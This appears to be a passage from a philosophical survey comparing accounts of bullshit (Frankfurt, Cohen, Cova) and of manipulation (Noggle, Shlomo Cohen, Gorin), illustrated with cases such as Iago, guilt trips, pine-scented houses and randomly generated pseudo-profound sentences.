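Cohen describes the academic kind of bullshit as discourse that is obscure and that nobody could make clear. If someone seems to have clarified it, the result is no longer recognisable as a version of the original. He calls this "unclarifiable unclarity". It can lie in a sentence itself, in the sentence's point, or in its connection with the next sentence. For example, Wittgenstein's remark that we would not understand a lion if it could speak is clear enough as a sentence, but a reader may doubt that it has any graspable point in its context.

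Cohen borrows a test from Arthur Brown, on which a text is unclear if adding or removing a "not" makes it no more or less plausible, because anyone who understood a claim would react differently to its denial. Cohen offers the test only as a sufficient condition for unclarity, and the result depends on the reader. Someone who knows no physics may find a correct sentence about entropy and its denial equally plausible, even if nothing is wrong with the sentence.

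He argues for examining the text rather than the author by pointing to how people defend difficult philosophers. Those who call Hegel or Heidegger a bullshitter don't usually doubt that he cared about truth. His defenders try to show that his writing makes sense if read resourcefully, rather than collecting evidence of his sincerity. That would be a strange reply if the charge were indifference to truth. The argument is less convincing outside academia, though. The sentences of Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator already make sense, so nobody could clear him of the charge by paraphrasing them.

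Cohen also had a practical reason for attacking the product, "which is visible, and not the process, which is not". He wanted to campaign against academic bullshit without accusing innocent people of dishonesty. He believed that many philosophers aim at obscurity, but Michael Otsuka suggested to him that others aim at profundity. Even these academics can see that their work isn't profound when they write it clearly, but obscure writing makes this hard for anyone to show, so they can safely go on thinking that it is profound.

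Cohen had not always separated bullshit from the person who produces it. Lewis quotes a definition Cohen gave in 2000, two years before his paper on Frankfurt, in which a bullshitter is someone who won't respond honestly to criticism. He may abandon a position when somebody attacks it, but he doesn't weigh the objection. He just moves to another obscure position to avoid defeat. This definition describes a recognisable type of debater, but it wouldn't apply to Balibar if he responded honestly to criticism.

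Good poetry is a problem for the later definition, since a poem may also be impossible to clarify. Cohen can't exempt poems on the grounds that poets don't offer them as contributions to knowledge, because he wants to leave intentions out, and the same words would then be bullshit or not depending on what their author offered them as. He therefore adds that bullshit also lacks suggestiveness, meaning the power to stimulate thought, which an unclarifiable poem may have. The definition still leaves out the author's intentions, but it now depends on the reader, because a text that suggests nothing to one person may stimulate another's thinking.

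### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt answered Cohen in 2002, and the 2025 edition of *On Bullshit* reprints his answer as a postscript. Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) summarises the answer. Frankfurt asked what counts as "clear", a word Cohen had declined to define, and said that this left Cohen open to his own charge of unclarity. He also asked how unclear, and how consistently unclear, a text must be to count as bullshit, and how anyone could establish that a text is unclarifiable *by nature*. A text may look absurd because it is original and complex, and scholars may make sense of it later.

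The first two questions weaken Cohen's account only a little. People use "clear" competently without a definition, and Frankfurt doesn't say exactly how little a speaker must care about truth either. The last question is more serious because it undermines Cohen's reason for attacking the product. Readers can see that a text is unclear, but they can't see that it is unclarifiable, because that is a prediction that every future attempt to explain it will fail.

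Lewis thinks the prediction has already failed for Althusser. Readers have spent fifty years criticising and revising his concepts, and lucid explanations of several of them now exist. Cohen could answer that these explanations replace what Althusser wrote instead of clarifying it. Cohen's definition allows this answer, but Althusser's admirers and critics are unlikely to agree on whether a clear paraphrase is still recognisable as the same claim.

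Frankfurt did not deny that there are other kinds of bullshit. Cohen had called Frankfurt's subject just one flower in the lush garden of bullshit. *A Critique of Pure BS* (McLemee, 2005) reports Frankfurt's written reply that he didn't doubt this and was reluctant to endorse it only because "bullshit is an animal product and not a plant".

Frankfurt's and Cohen's definitions together still leave out some bullshit. In *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, Maes and Schaubroeck give the example of an astrologer who predicts an earthquake on a particular date. He is sincere, so Frankfurt's definition doesn't cover him, and his prediction is clear, so Cohen's doesn't either. Maes and Schaubroeck suggest giving more weight to another defect that Cohen mentions in passing, argument that is grossly deficient in logic or in sensitivity to evidence. Cohen also mentions "irretrievably speculative"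 comments, such as the confident remark that sex takes up far more of people's thoughts today than it did a century ago, an example he owes to David Miller.

Even some of the Althusserian theses that prompted Cohen's account don't fit his definition. As Cova points out, a thesis with a dull true reading and an exciting false one can be clarified in two ways. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such statements "deepities". For example, "everything is political" may mean that politics has some bearing on most things, which is true but unsurprising, or that people only ever act from political motives, which would be startling but is false.

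### Fish and potatoes

Sebastian Marx, an American comedian who once waited tables in France, tells audiences about a dish of fish and potatoes called the "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". Cova pairs this example with a CV in which someone who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet says he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity" at a professor's laboratory.

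Cova calls both of these "truth-tracking" bullshit. The menu writer would never have given that name to a plate of venison, and experienced diners can guess from it roughly what will arrive. He probably asked the chef what went into each dish. So he is neither indifferent to the truth nor careless about it, and unlike Carson's politician, he does answer the question of what there is to eat. One could reply that he is indifferent to the truth of what he *implies*. Cova doubts that the name implies anything definite beyond a general impression. He adds that the name would still be bullshit if the writer had deliberately given people too flattering an idea of the food.

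What the menu and the CV have in common, he thinks, is that they impress people at first and deflate as soon as someone asks what they really mean. His definition of bullshit has two parts. A claim is bullshit if:

- it "is presented as or appears at first sight" to be an interesting contribution to some inquiry;
- a minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find its contribution much less interesting.

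For Cova, a claim is interesting if it answers a question that matters to us and does so in a surprising or illuminating way. The minimally competent inquirer need not be a specialist, but she understands the terms, can spot obviously bad reasoning, and knows what most people around her know. She looks more closely at a claim by first asking what it means and then checking it against information that is easy to find. Cova deliberately keeps this standard low, so a scientist who proposes a bold but plausible hypothesis is not talking bullshit if a colleague needs years of work to disprove it.

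A claim can fail this inspection in several ways:

- It may be meaningless. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan closed a television interview in 1973 with two sentences of wordplay about loss, betting and the father. A colleague reportedly asked him later what he had meant, and he said that he had done it for the assonances.
- It may be meaningful but obviously false, like the claim that homeopathy cures cancer.
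- It may be true but trivial, like the grand name for fish and potatoes.
- It may be neither false nor trivial, but impossible to support with evidence, as Miller's remark about sex seems to be.
- It may be true and well supported but irrelevant, like the politician's praise of the Supreme Court.

This explains the difference between the two Johns. Anyone who checks can find out that homeopathy doesn't cure cancer, so the claim that it does is bullshit no matter who makes it or how he came to believe it. The claim that homeopathy doesn't work passes the same check, so it isn't bullshit. The verdicts on the advisers also differ from those of Frankfurt's followers. The strategic adviser's statement is true and gives the client a good reason to buy, so it isn't bullshit, whatever he would have said otherwise. The lying adviser and the mistaken adviser make the same claim, so if their clients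 could find the same information, either both statements are bullshit or neither is.

Cova also argues that his account makes it easier to say what is wrong with bullshit. On accounts like Frankfurt's, a piece of bullshit may be true, interesting and relevant, and then we can criticise only the person who produced it. On Cova's account, bullshit gives people a pleasure that lasts only as long as they don't look into it, so it discourages them from inquiring and makes them resent those who do. He thinks his account also explains why conscientious people produce bullshit. For example, professors who despise hyperbole write hyperbolic letters of reference because their students have to compete with students whose professors do the same.

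### Hype, jokes and audiences

If reference letters are bullshit, perhaps all hype is. Cova would accept much of this. Andrew Aberdein describes someone who tells a critically injured person that help is on its way, without knowing whether it is, to keep the person from losing heart. Aberdein denies that this is bullshit, but Cova says it definitely is. Mild exaggeration doesn't count as bullshit for Cova, since the claim has to turn out *much* less interesting than it seemed. But he doesn't say how much less, and Frankfurt could ask him the question he asked Cohen about unclarity.

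Jokes are harder to exclude from Cova's definition of bullshit. Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "Local man walks on water" above a photograph of a frozen lake. The claim appears astonishing but becomes trivial once the reader sees the photograph. It seems to satisfy both parts of the definition, though most readers would just call it a joke. An account like Frankfurt's can exempt jokes because the joker isn't hiding anything, but Cova's definition has no such exemption.

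The definition also seems to leave out some things that people call bullshit. According to Cova, a cheating husband who says he had lunch with Bob from the Accounting Department has told a lie but not bullshit, because his claim doesn't purport to be interesting, whereas a claim to have had lunch with Barack Obama would. Yet if his wife doesn't believe him, she might well answer "bullshit". Cova could say that she is only using the word as a general term of abuse, as Frankfurt warned that people do.

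Another difficulty is that people find different things interesting. Cova says in a note that interestingness is "response-dependent", meaning that whether a claim is interesting depends on how people respond to it. He accepts that the same sentence can therefore be bullshit in one setting and not in another. The claim that the Earth is at the centre of the solar system is bullshit in Europe today but wasn't in the fifteenth century, when a minimally competent person could not have seen through it. Moberger uses cases like this to argue that the fault lies in the speaker. Cova replies that they show only that social context matters.

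But a French diner who knows the code reads "fisherman's hodgepodge", thinks of fish and potatoes, and orders. The name never impressed him, so it doesn't become less impressive once he understands it. To call the name bullshit in his case too, Cova can appeal to other diners, or he can say that the restaurant *presents* the dish as something special. But presenting is something people do. So although Cova calls his account output-based, he can't apply it without considering how the words strike an audience or how somebody meant them to look.

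He openly refers to the speaker again when he defines the activity of bullshitting. He can't define it as producing bullshit on purpose, because he thinks people can bullshit without producing any. For example, a fake expert memorises a few facts that any student of the subject would know and repeats them to an audience that finds them new. A public figure condemns things that deserve it, but only to improve his image. A perfume advertisement may make no claim, and viewers still feel that the company is bullshitting them.

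According to Cova, a person bullshits when she communicates something while caring more about the general impression she leaves than about the particular claims her audience accepts. She must also be aware that she has no good reason to think what she presents or hints at warrants that impression. Cova adds this second condition because, without it, a well-qualified applicant who hopes her honest CV will impress an employer would be bullshitting.

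This is close to Frankfurt's description of the Fourth of July orator, as Cova acknowledges. He concedes that bullshitting involves dishonesty and that listeners may be unable to detect it from what the speaker says. But he still rejects the claim he set out to replace, that bullshit is whatever bullshitters produce. On his account, the sincere homeopath's theory is still bullshit and the fake expert's facts are not. However, he now needs separate definitions for the noun and the verb, as Cohen did, connected only by the idea of seeming more impressive than one should.

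### Sentences that nobody meant

Some bullshit seems to have no speaker. In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues began a line of psychological research on what they called "pseudo-profound bullshit". Cova says they took statements from programs that generate them at random, such as "The New Age Bullshit Generator" and "Wisdom of Chopra". They defined bullshit as something that "implies but does not contain adequate meaning or truth", which describes what is said rather than the speaker's purpose.

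In later studies, Cova and his co-workers found that the more profound people think such statements are, the more they report feeling moved or touched by them. Work by Sacha Altay and colleagues in 2023 suggests that people are more likely to find positive statements profound than negative ones. These results fit Cova's view that bullshit is enjoyable, but they don't show that the enjoyment stops anyone from inquiring further. Cova infers that by assuming that the enjoyment would fade if people began to think critically.

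Anthony Evans and colleagues made a scientific version in 2020 by mixing real and fake statements. One fake statement begins "In all thermal equilibria, if no surface tension is applied", and a real one is about the increase of entropy. Cova admits he couldn't tell which was which. He still thinks the fake one is bullshit, because most people with a basic grasp of the relevant physics could tell them apart.

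A random generator has no motives, so it can't be indifferent to truth as the orator is, or hide such indifference. If its sentences are bullshit, there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. Cova extends the point to text from large language models. A defender of Frankfurt might point to a person behind the program, such as the programmer, or a psychologist who lets people think that somebody meant the sentence. But then the sentence would become bullshit only when someone passed it off as meaningful, and a reader who came across it on a screen and knew its source couldn't call it bullshit.

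Craig Dalton objected that Pennycook's statements might not be bullshit, since they could have given readers "glimpses of insight and wisdom". Cohen had the same problem with poetry. The objection doesn't help Frankfurt, because Dalton defends the statements by what readers might get out of them and treats their origin as irrelevant. Cova needn't accept it either, because we can credit the insight to the reader, as we would credit a person who had a good idea while looking at a cloud.

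Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, defends the purpose side by explaining why audiences call what someone says bullshit. When people can make no sense of a statement, they reasonably suppose that the speaker wasn't trying to get them to understand and believe it, so they call it bullshit. This judgment is reasonable but sometimes wrong, because a speaker may use jargon in earnest and still not be understood. Conversely, a speaker who says something true in jargon is bullshitting if his main aim is to intimidate people who can't follow it.

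Easwaran thinks "nonsense" is already an adequate word for Cohen's unclarifiable texts. He would rather keep "bullshit" parallel to "lie", which depends on the speaker's state of mind. By his standard, obscure writers, including honest Althusserians, are not bullshitting if they really want their readers to believe what they have written. His explanation also suggests another way to understand the defence of Hegel. On this reading, showing that Hegel's text makes sense removes a reason to suspect that he wasn't trying to tell his readers anything.

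Cova argues the reverse, that people first notice that a claim is meaningless, false or trivial. Then, out of charity, they conclude that the speaker didn't care about truth, because the alternative is that he is rather stupid. Cova thinks this is why accounts like Frankfurt's are attractive, and that their defenders are too charitable.

Easwaran and Cova agree, then, that people infer something about the speaker from a bad text. One way to find out whether people use "bullshit" to describe the text or the speaker's part in it is to see whether they take the word back when that inference turns out to be wrong. Someone who has called a statement a lie should take the word back on learning that the speaker believed it. Johnson's teachers do the same with "bullshit" when they decide that a muddled essay was the best the student could do. But Cohen went on calling Balibar's sentence bullshit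 while vouching for Balibar, and people who have called a randomly generated sentence bullshit probably wouldn't take the word back after learning that a program had produced it. Easwaran can reply that "nonsense" would be the better word in both cases, since he is proposing a useful concept and doesn't claim to match everyday usage exactly. Cova says much the same about his own definition, so neither has to treat these reactions as decisive.

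## Manipulation as causing false beliefs and other mistakes

People who judge bullshit by its content can examine the sentence itself. Examining the sentence seldom reveals manipulation, because an honest friend could have told Dina about the party in the same words David used. Philosophers who look for the fault outside the manipulator's motives therefore tend to look in the listener's mind, where the most obvious fault is a false belief.

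In a passage from *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin gives a test for manipulation that requires both deception and a conflict with the target's putative will. A nurse who tells a nervous patient that the injection won't hurt deceives him, but if he came in wanting the injection, she isn't acting against his will. T. M. Scanlon, discussing promises, likewise condemns manipulation as a way of inducing false beliefs and expectations. Critics of advertising often have something similar in mind when they object to cigarette companies linking a vigorous cowboy to a product that causes lung cancer.

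Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, suggests that philosophers may have written so little about manipulation because they assumed it always works by deception. If it did, we would not need a separate theory of what is wrong with it.

### Guilt trips and bad timing

Shlomo Cohen (2023) argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that manipulation can be completely transparent. In his example, a mother objects to a trivial decision of her grown-up daughter's that is none of her business. She reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her, and asks how she can treat her own mother this way. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, and it works anyway. She feels guiltier than she should, but she need not believe anything false.

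Radim Bělohrad has tried to save the simpler view. He argues that manipulators always hide their intentions, so their victims are at least mistaken about those. He allows that a victim may see through the manipulator, but thinks we should ask whether the manipulator could openly state her intention and still succeed. Cohen doesn't see why this should matter, because the mother's reproach can produce guilt even in someone who knows its purpose. If she merely announced that she *could* make her daughter feel guilty, she wouldn't be making the reproach that produces the guilt.

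Cohen also denies that hiding an intention always amounts to deception. In his example, Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but instead goes to her neighbour Isaac, who once took pride in his carpentry and has felt worthless since his stroke. She plays on his vanity and his soft spot for her, and he is soon taking measurements. Isaac thinks she came because she wanted his help, but her real purpose was to help him. Cohen thinks she manipulated him without deceiving him, because she did need a shelf and neighbours don't have to explain their motives to each other. This reply is weaker than the first, since Nicole expects Isaac to form a false belief about her visit and arranges things so that he will. On the traditional definition, that looks like deception, even if it was kind. But the daughter's case is enough to show that Goodin's test is too narrow.

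Manipulation that works through attention raises a different problem. Noggle imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack brings this up, hoping to make her anxious enough that he can bully her into visiting his family. Jill already knew that layoffs were a real possibility, so Jack hasn't given her a false belief, but he has made her pay attention to the wrong thing at the wrong time.

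### Three levers

Noggle's account is meant to cover all of these cases. He compares the manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers, which are the victim's beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has its own ideals, and people normally try to live up to them:

- A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to the situation.
- A desire should fit the person's own beliefs about what she has most reason to do.
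- An emotion should rest on true beliefs, be the right emotion for the situation, and make things stand out only as much as their importance warrants.

To act manipulatively is to *attempt* to make someone fall short of these ideals. Noggle adds in a note that, strictly, the attempt is to make them fall further short than they already do, since few of us have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions.

The ideal for desires covers temptation. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, he is telling the truth, but he is trying to make Christ want most something that Christ doesn't think he has most reason to do. The ideal also covers a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If they really conditioned him, he came to want to stand there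 without thinking he had any reason to.

The ideals for emotions cover the mother's guilt trip and the case of Paul, who wants his friend Peter to dislike Mary. When Mary has to cancel a picnic, Paul tries to make Peter angry with her, although only sadness would be fitting.

Noggle's best example is Iago, who persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. He starts with insinuations about Desdemona and Cassio, which make Othello suspicious without committing Iago to much. Othello then starts to notice things he would have ignored before, such as a misplaced handkerchief that turns up in Cassio's possession. Iago keeps directing his attention to whatever seems to support the suspicion, knowing that it is irrelevant or false. Eventually Othello believes that Desdemona has betrayed him. His jealousy would be appropriate if she had, but she hasn't, so the emotion is faulty too. Iago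 inflames it until Othello kills her. Noggle says that Iago does all this without lying outright. (That is generous to Iago, who also claims to have heard Cassio talking to Desdemona in his sleep.)

Iago clearly deceives Othello, but describing only the final false belief would leave out most of Iago's technique. He changes what Othello notices before changing his beliefs, and he encourages both Othello's jealousy and the belief behind it.

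The account also explains why appeals to emotion are often innocent. Someone may describe starving children in vivid detail because she thinks you give their suffering too little weight. A therapist may use conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient already thinks he should do. Noggle counts neither as manipulation, because both are trying to move the levers towards the ideal settings. He thinks no technique is inherently manipulative, since the same technique can move someone towards those settings or away from them.

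Claudia Mills had published a similar account the year before, and Noggle acknowledges its influence. Her manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. He treats reasons as tools, so a bad reason may suit him as well as a good one, or better. Moti Gorin offers counterexamples in which the reasons are good. Mills's account and Noggle's are nearly the same when it comes to beliefs. But Skinner's students offered him no reasons at all. Noggle remarks that such cases are frustrating partly because the manipulator has stopped using reasons altogether.

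### Whose mistake is it?

People disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so a definition of manipulation needs a standard for judging them. Noggle considers using objective ideals, the ideals of the person being influenced, or the influencer's view of what is ideal for that person. He chooses the influencer's view, and Mills does the same when she requires that manipulators know the reasons they offer are bad.

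Noggle has two arguments for this. The first is that manipulation should work like lying. Sartre's prisoner lied when he said that his comrade was in the cemetery, even though the man was in fact there. Similarly, Noggle thinks, you manipulate someone if you try to lead him away from what you take to be the right belief or feeling, even if you are mistaken. The second is that people should be able to tell when they are breaking a rule. If manipulation depended on what really is relevant or appropriate, people would often manipulate others without knowing it, and it makes little sense to forbid what they can't recognise themselves doing.

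The disadvantage is that it becomes hard for anyone else to know whether a person is manipulating someone. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones was, how angry he thought Jones ought to be, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle accepts this, and concludes that a norm against manipulation should make people examine their own intentions rather than encourage them to blame others. He adds that we are most likely to know these things about friends and lovers, and that blaming them is usually not the best approach.

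*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and practical rationality. It avoids them by making the speaker's purpose essential. Iago would still have acted manipulatively if Othello had laughed at his insinuations, whereas an honest friend who aroused the same jealousy with an innocent remark would not have. The definition therefore places the fault in the speaker's intention to cause a mistake, and the mistake matters only because it identifies that intention.

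For Noggle, a manipulator must be trying to cause a mistake, which is a narrower purpose than the ones people usually complain about. Whether he is selfish doesn't matter. The strategic adviser gives his client a true and relevant reason in order to earn his commission, but he isn't trying to cause a mistake and so doesn't manipulate the client. The paternalistic adviser earns nothing but does manipulate his client, because he wants the client to be more frightened of a poor old age than he thinks the facts warrant. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the lapse is typically or likely not in the target's interest, which makes the paternalistic adviser a harder case. The careless adviser also seems not to manipulate, since he has no view about whether his claim is true and so isn't trying to lead anyone away from the truth. Dunstan (2023) defends an account descended from Noggle's in *Manipulation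 and Influence* and, perhaps for this reason, argues for extending it to cover manipulation by bullshit.

Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein prefer an objective standard. Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". The influencer need not think that the means have this effect. Sunstein's working definition, which Shlomo Cohen quotes, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The definition doesn't depend on what the influencer thinks is sufficient.

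Suppose a sincere bigot gives a speech that makes a crowd afraid of a harmless minority, and a cynical politician gives the same speech knowing that there is nothing to fear. Noggle holds that the cynic manipulates and the bigot doesn't, because the bigot is trying to give his audience the fear he thinks they should have. Noggle adds that the bigot may be the worse of the two, since he holds the pernicious beliefs himself. Hanna and Sunstein, however, can say that both men manipulate, provided that the speech works by arousing fear rather than by offering evidence.

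Noggle's verdict is easier to accept given how much sincerity it requires. A bigot who invents a crime to frighten people manipulates them, even if he thinks the fear itself is justified, because he wants them to believe in a crime that he knows didn't happen. He also manipulates them if he works them into a panic when he thinks they should only be wary. Few demagogues are likely to be sincere in every detail. But if one were, he would still lead his listeners astray by the same means as a cynic, and they could reasonably complain that he had played on their fears. Noggle calls sincere influence of this sort "counselling", which is a strange word for it. He is right that a sincere bigot isn't lying, but manipulation may not require insincerity as strictly as lying does.

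The opposite case is a would-be deceiver who tells the truth by accident. An estate agent wants to hurry a buyer, so he tells her that another couple is about to make an offer. He has made the couple up, but unknown to him, a real couple has just phoned his office to make an offer. The buyer believes something true and hurries, as she has good reason to. On Noggle's account the agent acted manipulatively, since he was trying to give her a false belief and a groundless sense of urgency. But her deliberation was, if anything, better informed than before, so by an objective standard it is hard to find a mistake, unless it was trusting someone who didn't know of any such couple.

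An objective theorist could say the agent tried to manipulate her and failed, just as a liar who happens to say something true fails to deceive. The disagreement is then partly about whether "manipulate" works like "lie", which describes what the speaker is trying to do, or like "deceive", which also requires success. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard counts, and these cases support her. It seems natural to say both that the agent was being manipulative and that the bigot's listeners were manipulated. Noggle treats *acting* manipulatively as the basic notion and *being* manipulated as secondary, which fits the agent's case better than the listeners'.

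### Nagging and weakness of will

A teenager who nags her parents for a phone isn't misleading them about anything. The same is true of friends who jeer at someone until he smokes, or a man who makes it clear that he will be unbearable all weekend if he doesn't get his way, since he probably will be. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but he agrees because he thinks it will improve his relationship with the doctor, and he may well be right.

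Noggle's 1996 account of sulking covers only some of these cases. In his example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves, which is a mistake about relevance. But Gretel may give his preference the weight it deserves and still choose his restaurant, because she wouldn't enjoy dinner anywhere with him sulking.

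One response is that there are two kinds of manipulation. As early as 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for such different things.

Noggle answers that pressure also works by causing a mistake. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that manipulative pressure succeeds only when the target acts akratically, meaning from weakness of will, against her own judgment of what is best. In his 2025 book, he made this part of what he calls the Mistake Account. He argues by elimination. If you offer me enough money to make selling you my car my best option, I have no reason to complain of manipulation. If you threaten something so bad that giving in becomes the least bad option, you have coerced me. Manipulative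 pressure makes refusing less pleasant, but not enough to make giving in the better choice, so it can work only on someone who gives in against her own judgment.

The nagging case fits this account well. The parents think that a phone would be bad for their daughter, and that this matters more than an evening of whining, but they give in to make the whining stop. They have made a mistake by their own standards, without acquiring a false belief. The account can then treat all manipulation as inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a weak-willed choice.

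Cohen isn't convinced that manipulation has to involve a mistake. He borrows an example from Barnhill in which your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you're discussing it, your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you correctly judge that going camping is now better than disappointing them. This still looks like manipulation, even though you haven't been weak-willed and you know exactly what your partner has done.

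Noggle's argument by elimination does not easily account for this case. Your partner has made camping your best option by making refusal worse for you, which is how coercion works in his scheme, but it would be absurd to call this coercion. The scheme seems to assume that pressure stops being manipulative once it is strong enough to make giving in sensible. That may be true of threats and large sums of money, but in families, people often manipulate each other by making a small concession the sensible thing to do.

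In another of Cohen's examples, your friend can't make final decisions. Everyone can see that one option is best by his own standards and that he will eventually choose it, but it may soon be gone. You pester him until he shouts "Okay, okay, okay" and chooses it. Cohen says that you manipulated him into the right decision. Noggle has more of a reply here, because he could say that the mistake was your friend's agitation rather than his choice. But if the option really was about to disappear, some agitation was appropriate.

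Cohen also questions whether giving in to more pressure than the reasons justify is always a mistake. People who live with others need some readiness to be swayed, partly because others may see things that they can't explain at the moment. He also points out that the strength of an incentive doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. An offer of money and an offer of sex may tempt someone equally, yet in many settings only the offer of sex would seem manipulative. If so, the kind of incentive matters, and comparing the size of the incentive with the size of the response leaves that out. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle cites Cohen and says it remains to be seen whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing.

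Cohen's beggar example raises a more general doubt about whether manipulation must involve a mistake. The beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father often gives to charity, but he would have walked past the same man in the street a minute earlier. In the shop, his hand is already in his pocket and he wants to set his children an example, so he gives. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated a man who acted on his own values and made no mistake. Noggle could reply that the beggar only chose the moment when the contrast between hunger and luxury would be clearest, much as a charity worker describes starving children in detail. That reply would be consistent, but it would require Noggle to deny that a carefully planned ambush is manipulative when the victim responds well out of decency.

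A similar problem arises with guilt. Noggle says it doesn't seem manipulative to make someone feel guilty for doing something clearly immoral. Cohen agrees that it usually isn't, but thinks a person can "rub it in" manipulatively even when the guilt is deserved. If he is right, whether an influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer brought about the target's state, as well as on whether that state is faulty.

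### Different routes to a false belief

Cohen had already made the route important in an earlier paper about false beliefs. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that a person can intentionally cause a false belief without deceiving anyone. He gives three examples:

- A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's identical orange ones.
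- Someone selling a house makes it smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate what it is worth.
- One shop adds a three per cent surcharge for paying by credit card. The shop next door describes the same difference in price as a discount for cash, and people wrongly conclude that it is cheaper.

Cohen thinks all three sellers manipulate their customers and none deceives them. On his account, a deceiver lets the victim's judgment work normally but gives it false content, while a manipulator who wants to cause a false belief interferes with how the judgment works. The second shopkeeper gives the same accurate information as the first and relies on his customers not to think about it carefully. The drug company doesn't say anything by making its pills blue, since they have to be some colour and a colour is neither true nor false.

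Cohen counts more than spoken falsehoods as deception. In an example of Kant's, a man packs a suitcase where others can see him so that they will think he is going on a journey. Cohen counts this as deception because everyone understands what packing a suitcase means. He also counts true statements with false implications, so Mary still deceives John when she says that Valentino has been ill for two weeks.

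But for Cohen, deception also requires that the falsehood be the *direct* cause of the false belief, meaning that the listener takes it to justify what he believes. Suppose I tell you a falsehood so implausible that you don't believe it on my word. You then decide that I would never risk saying it if it weren't true, so you believe it after all, as I had planned. Cohen says that I manipulated you but didn't deceive you, because the direct cause of your belief was your own misjudgment of my boldness. Many people would call this an unusually clever deception. Cohen accepts his conclusion anyway because he wants the distinction between manipulation and deception to matter morally, with deception normally the more serious.

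Vladimir Krstić rejects the distinction. He defends the traditional view that intentionally causing someone to acquire a false belief is enough for deception, which would make the pine-scented house a case of deception as well as manipulation. He and Chantelle Saville had earlier argued that a deceiver need not introduce false premises into the victim's reasoning, and that a manipulator may use someone's reasoning without interfering with it. They concluded that deception is manipulation that is purposeful and covert. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, also responds to Cohen, defining deception in terms of evidence.

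In his 2023 paper, Cohen replies that some deception isn't manipulation. In his example, Smith wakes up in a foul mood, and when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market, he says "No clue!", although he knows that it does. He lies only to end the conversation, and he has no interest in how she thinks and no plan that involves her. The case resembles Todd's man at the fork in the road, and it is also a problem for Noggle, who counts every lie as manipulation. Because Smith wants the passer-by to believe something false, Noggle has to say that he manipulated her, but most people would probably say only that he was rude and lied.

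The house is a harder case for Cohen than he allows. One buyer may notice the pine scent and infer that the owners have kept the place clean and aired. She is reasoning from a misleading sign, as Kant's observers do when they see the suitcase. Another buyer may feel cheerful and judge the kitchen to be better than it is. On Cohen's account, the seller has arguably deceived the first buyer and only manipulated the second, though he used the same scent on both. The seller may not know which will happen, and probably doesn't mind as long as someone offers too much. On Noggle's account, we wouldn't need to know which happened to call it manipulation, because the seller was hoping for a mistake in both cases.

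## Whether true statements and good reasons can manipulate

The seller with the pine-scented house hopes that his buyers will make a mistake. Gorin argues that a manipulator may instead want his listener to reason well from true premises, because good reasoning will lead her to believe or do what he wants.

A true statement can mislead, as Mary's answer to John did, and accounts that explain manipulation in terms of mistakes can easily cover such cases. Gorin makes the more surprising claim that one person can manipulate another by giving her only good reasons and sound arguments.

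### Gorin's argument

Gorin argues against the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, by which he means roughly the abilities to revise one's beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values, and act on the result. He considers several interpretations of the view and looks for a counterexample to each.

An influence bypasses someone's rational capacities if it doesn't engage them at all. In an example from Alfred Mele, a dean wants an academic to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her. Most manipulators, however, need their victims to think. In the case Gorin calls Election, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture in his speeches to attract religious conservatives. This works only if voters notice the quotations, infer that he is like them, and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

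Perhaps the candidate subverts the voters' reason instead. Gorin first takes subverting to mean putting someone into a state of mind in which she can't reason properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But in Futile Treatment, a doctor manipulates his patient without doing this. Ms Jackson is ninety, has at most six months to live, and demands an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't life-threatening. The doctor thinks the treatment would be wasted on her but doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. Rather than telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive it, he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10 per cent do not, and she decides that it is too risky. He has only exploited a bias she already had, without causing panic or compulsion.

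On a broader reading, subverting someone's reason means stopping it from doing its job of helping them achieve their own ends. This covers Ms Jackson, who wanted every chance of better health but was led by the doctor's choice of figure to turn one down. Gorin's counterexample is Lucrative Suicide. Jacques is convinced that life would have no meaning without God, and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. After thinking them over, Jacques accepts them and kills himself. James hasn't clouded Jacques's judgment or exploited a bias, and Jacques acts consistently with everything he believes.

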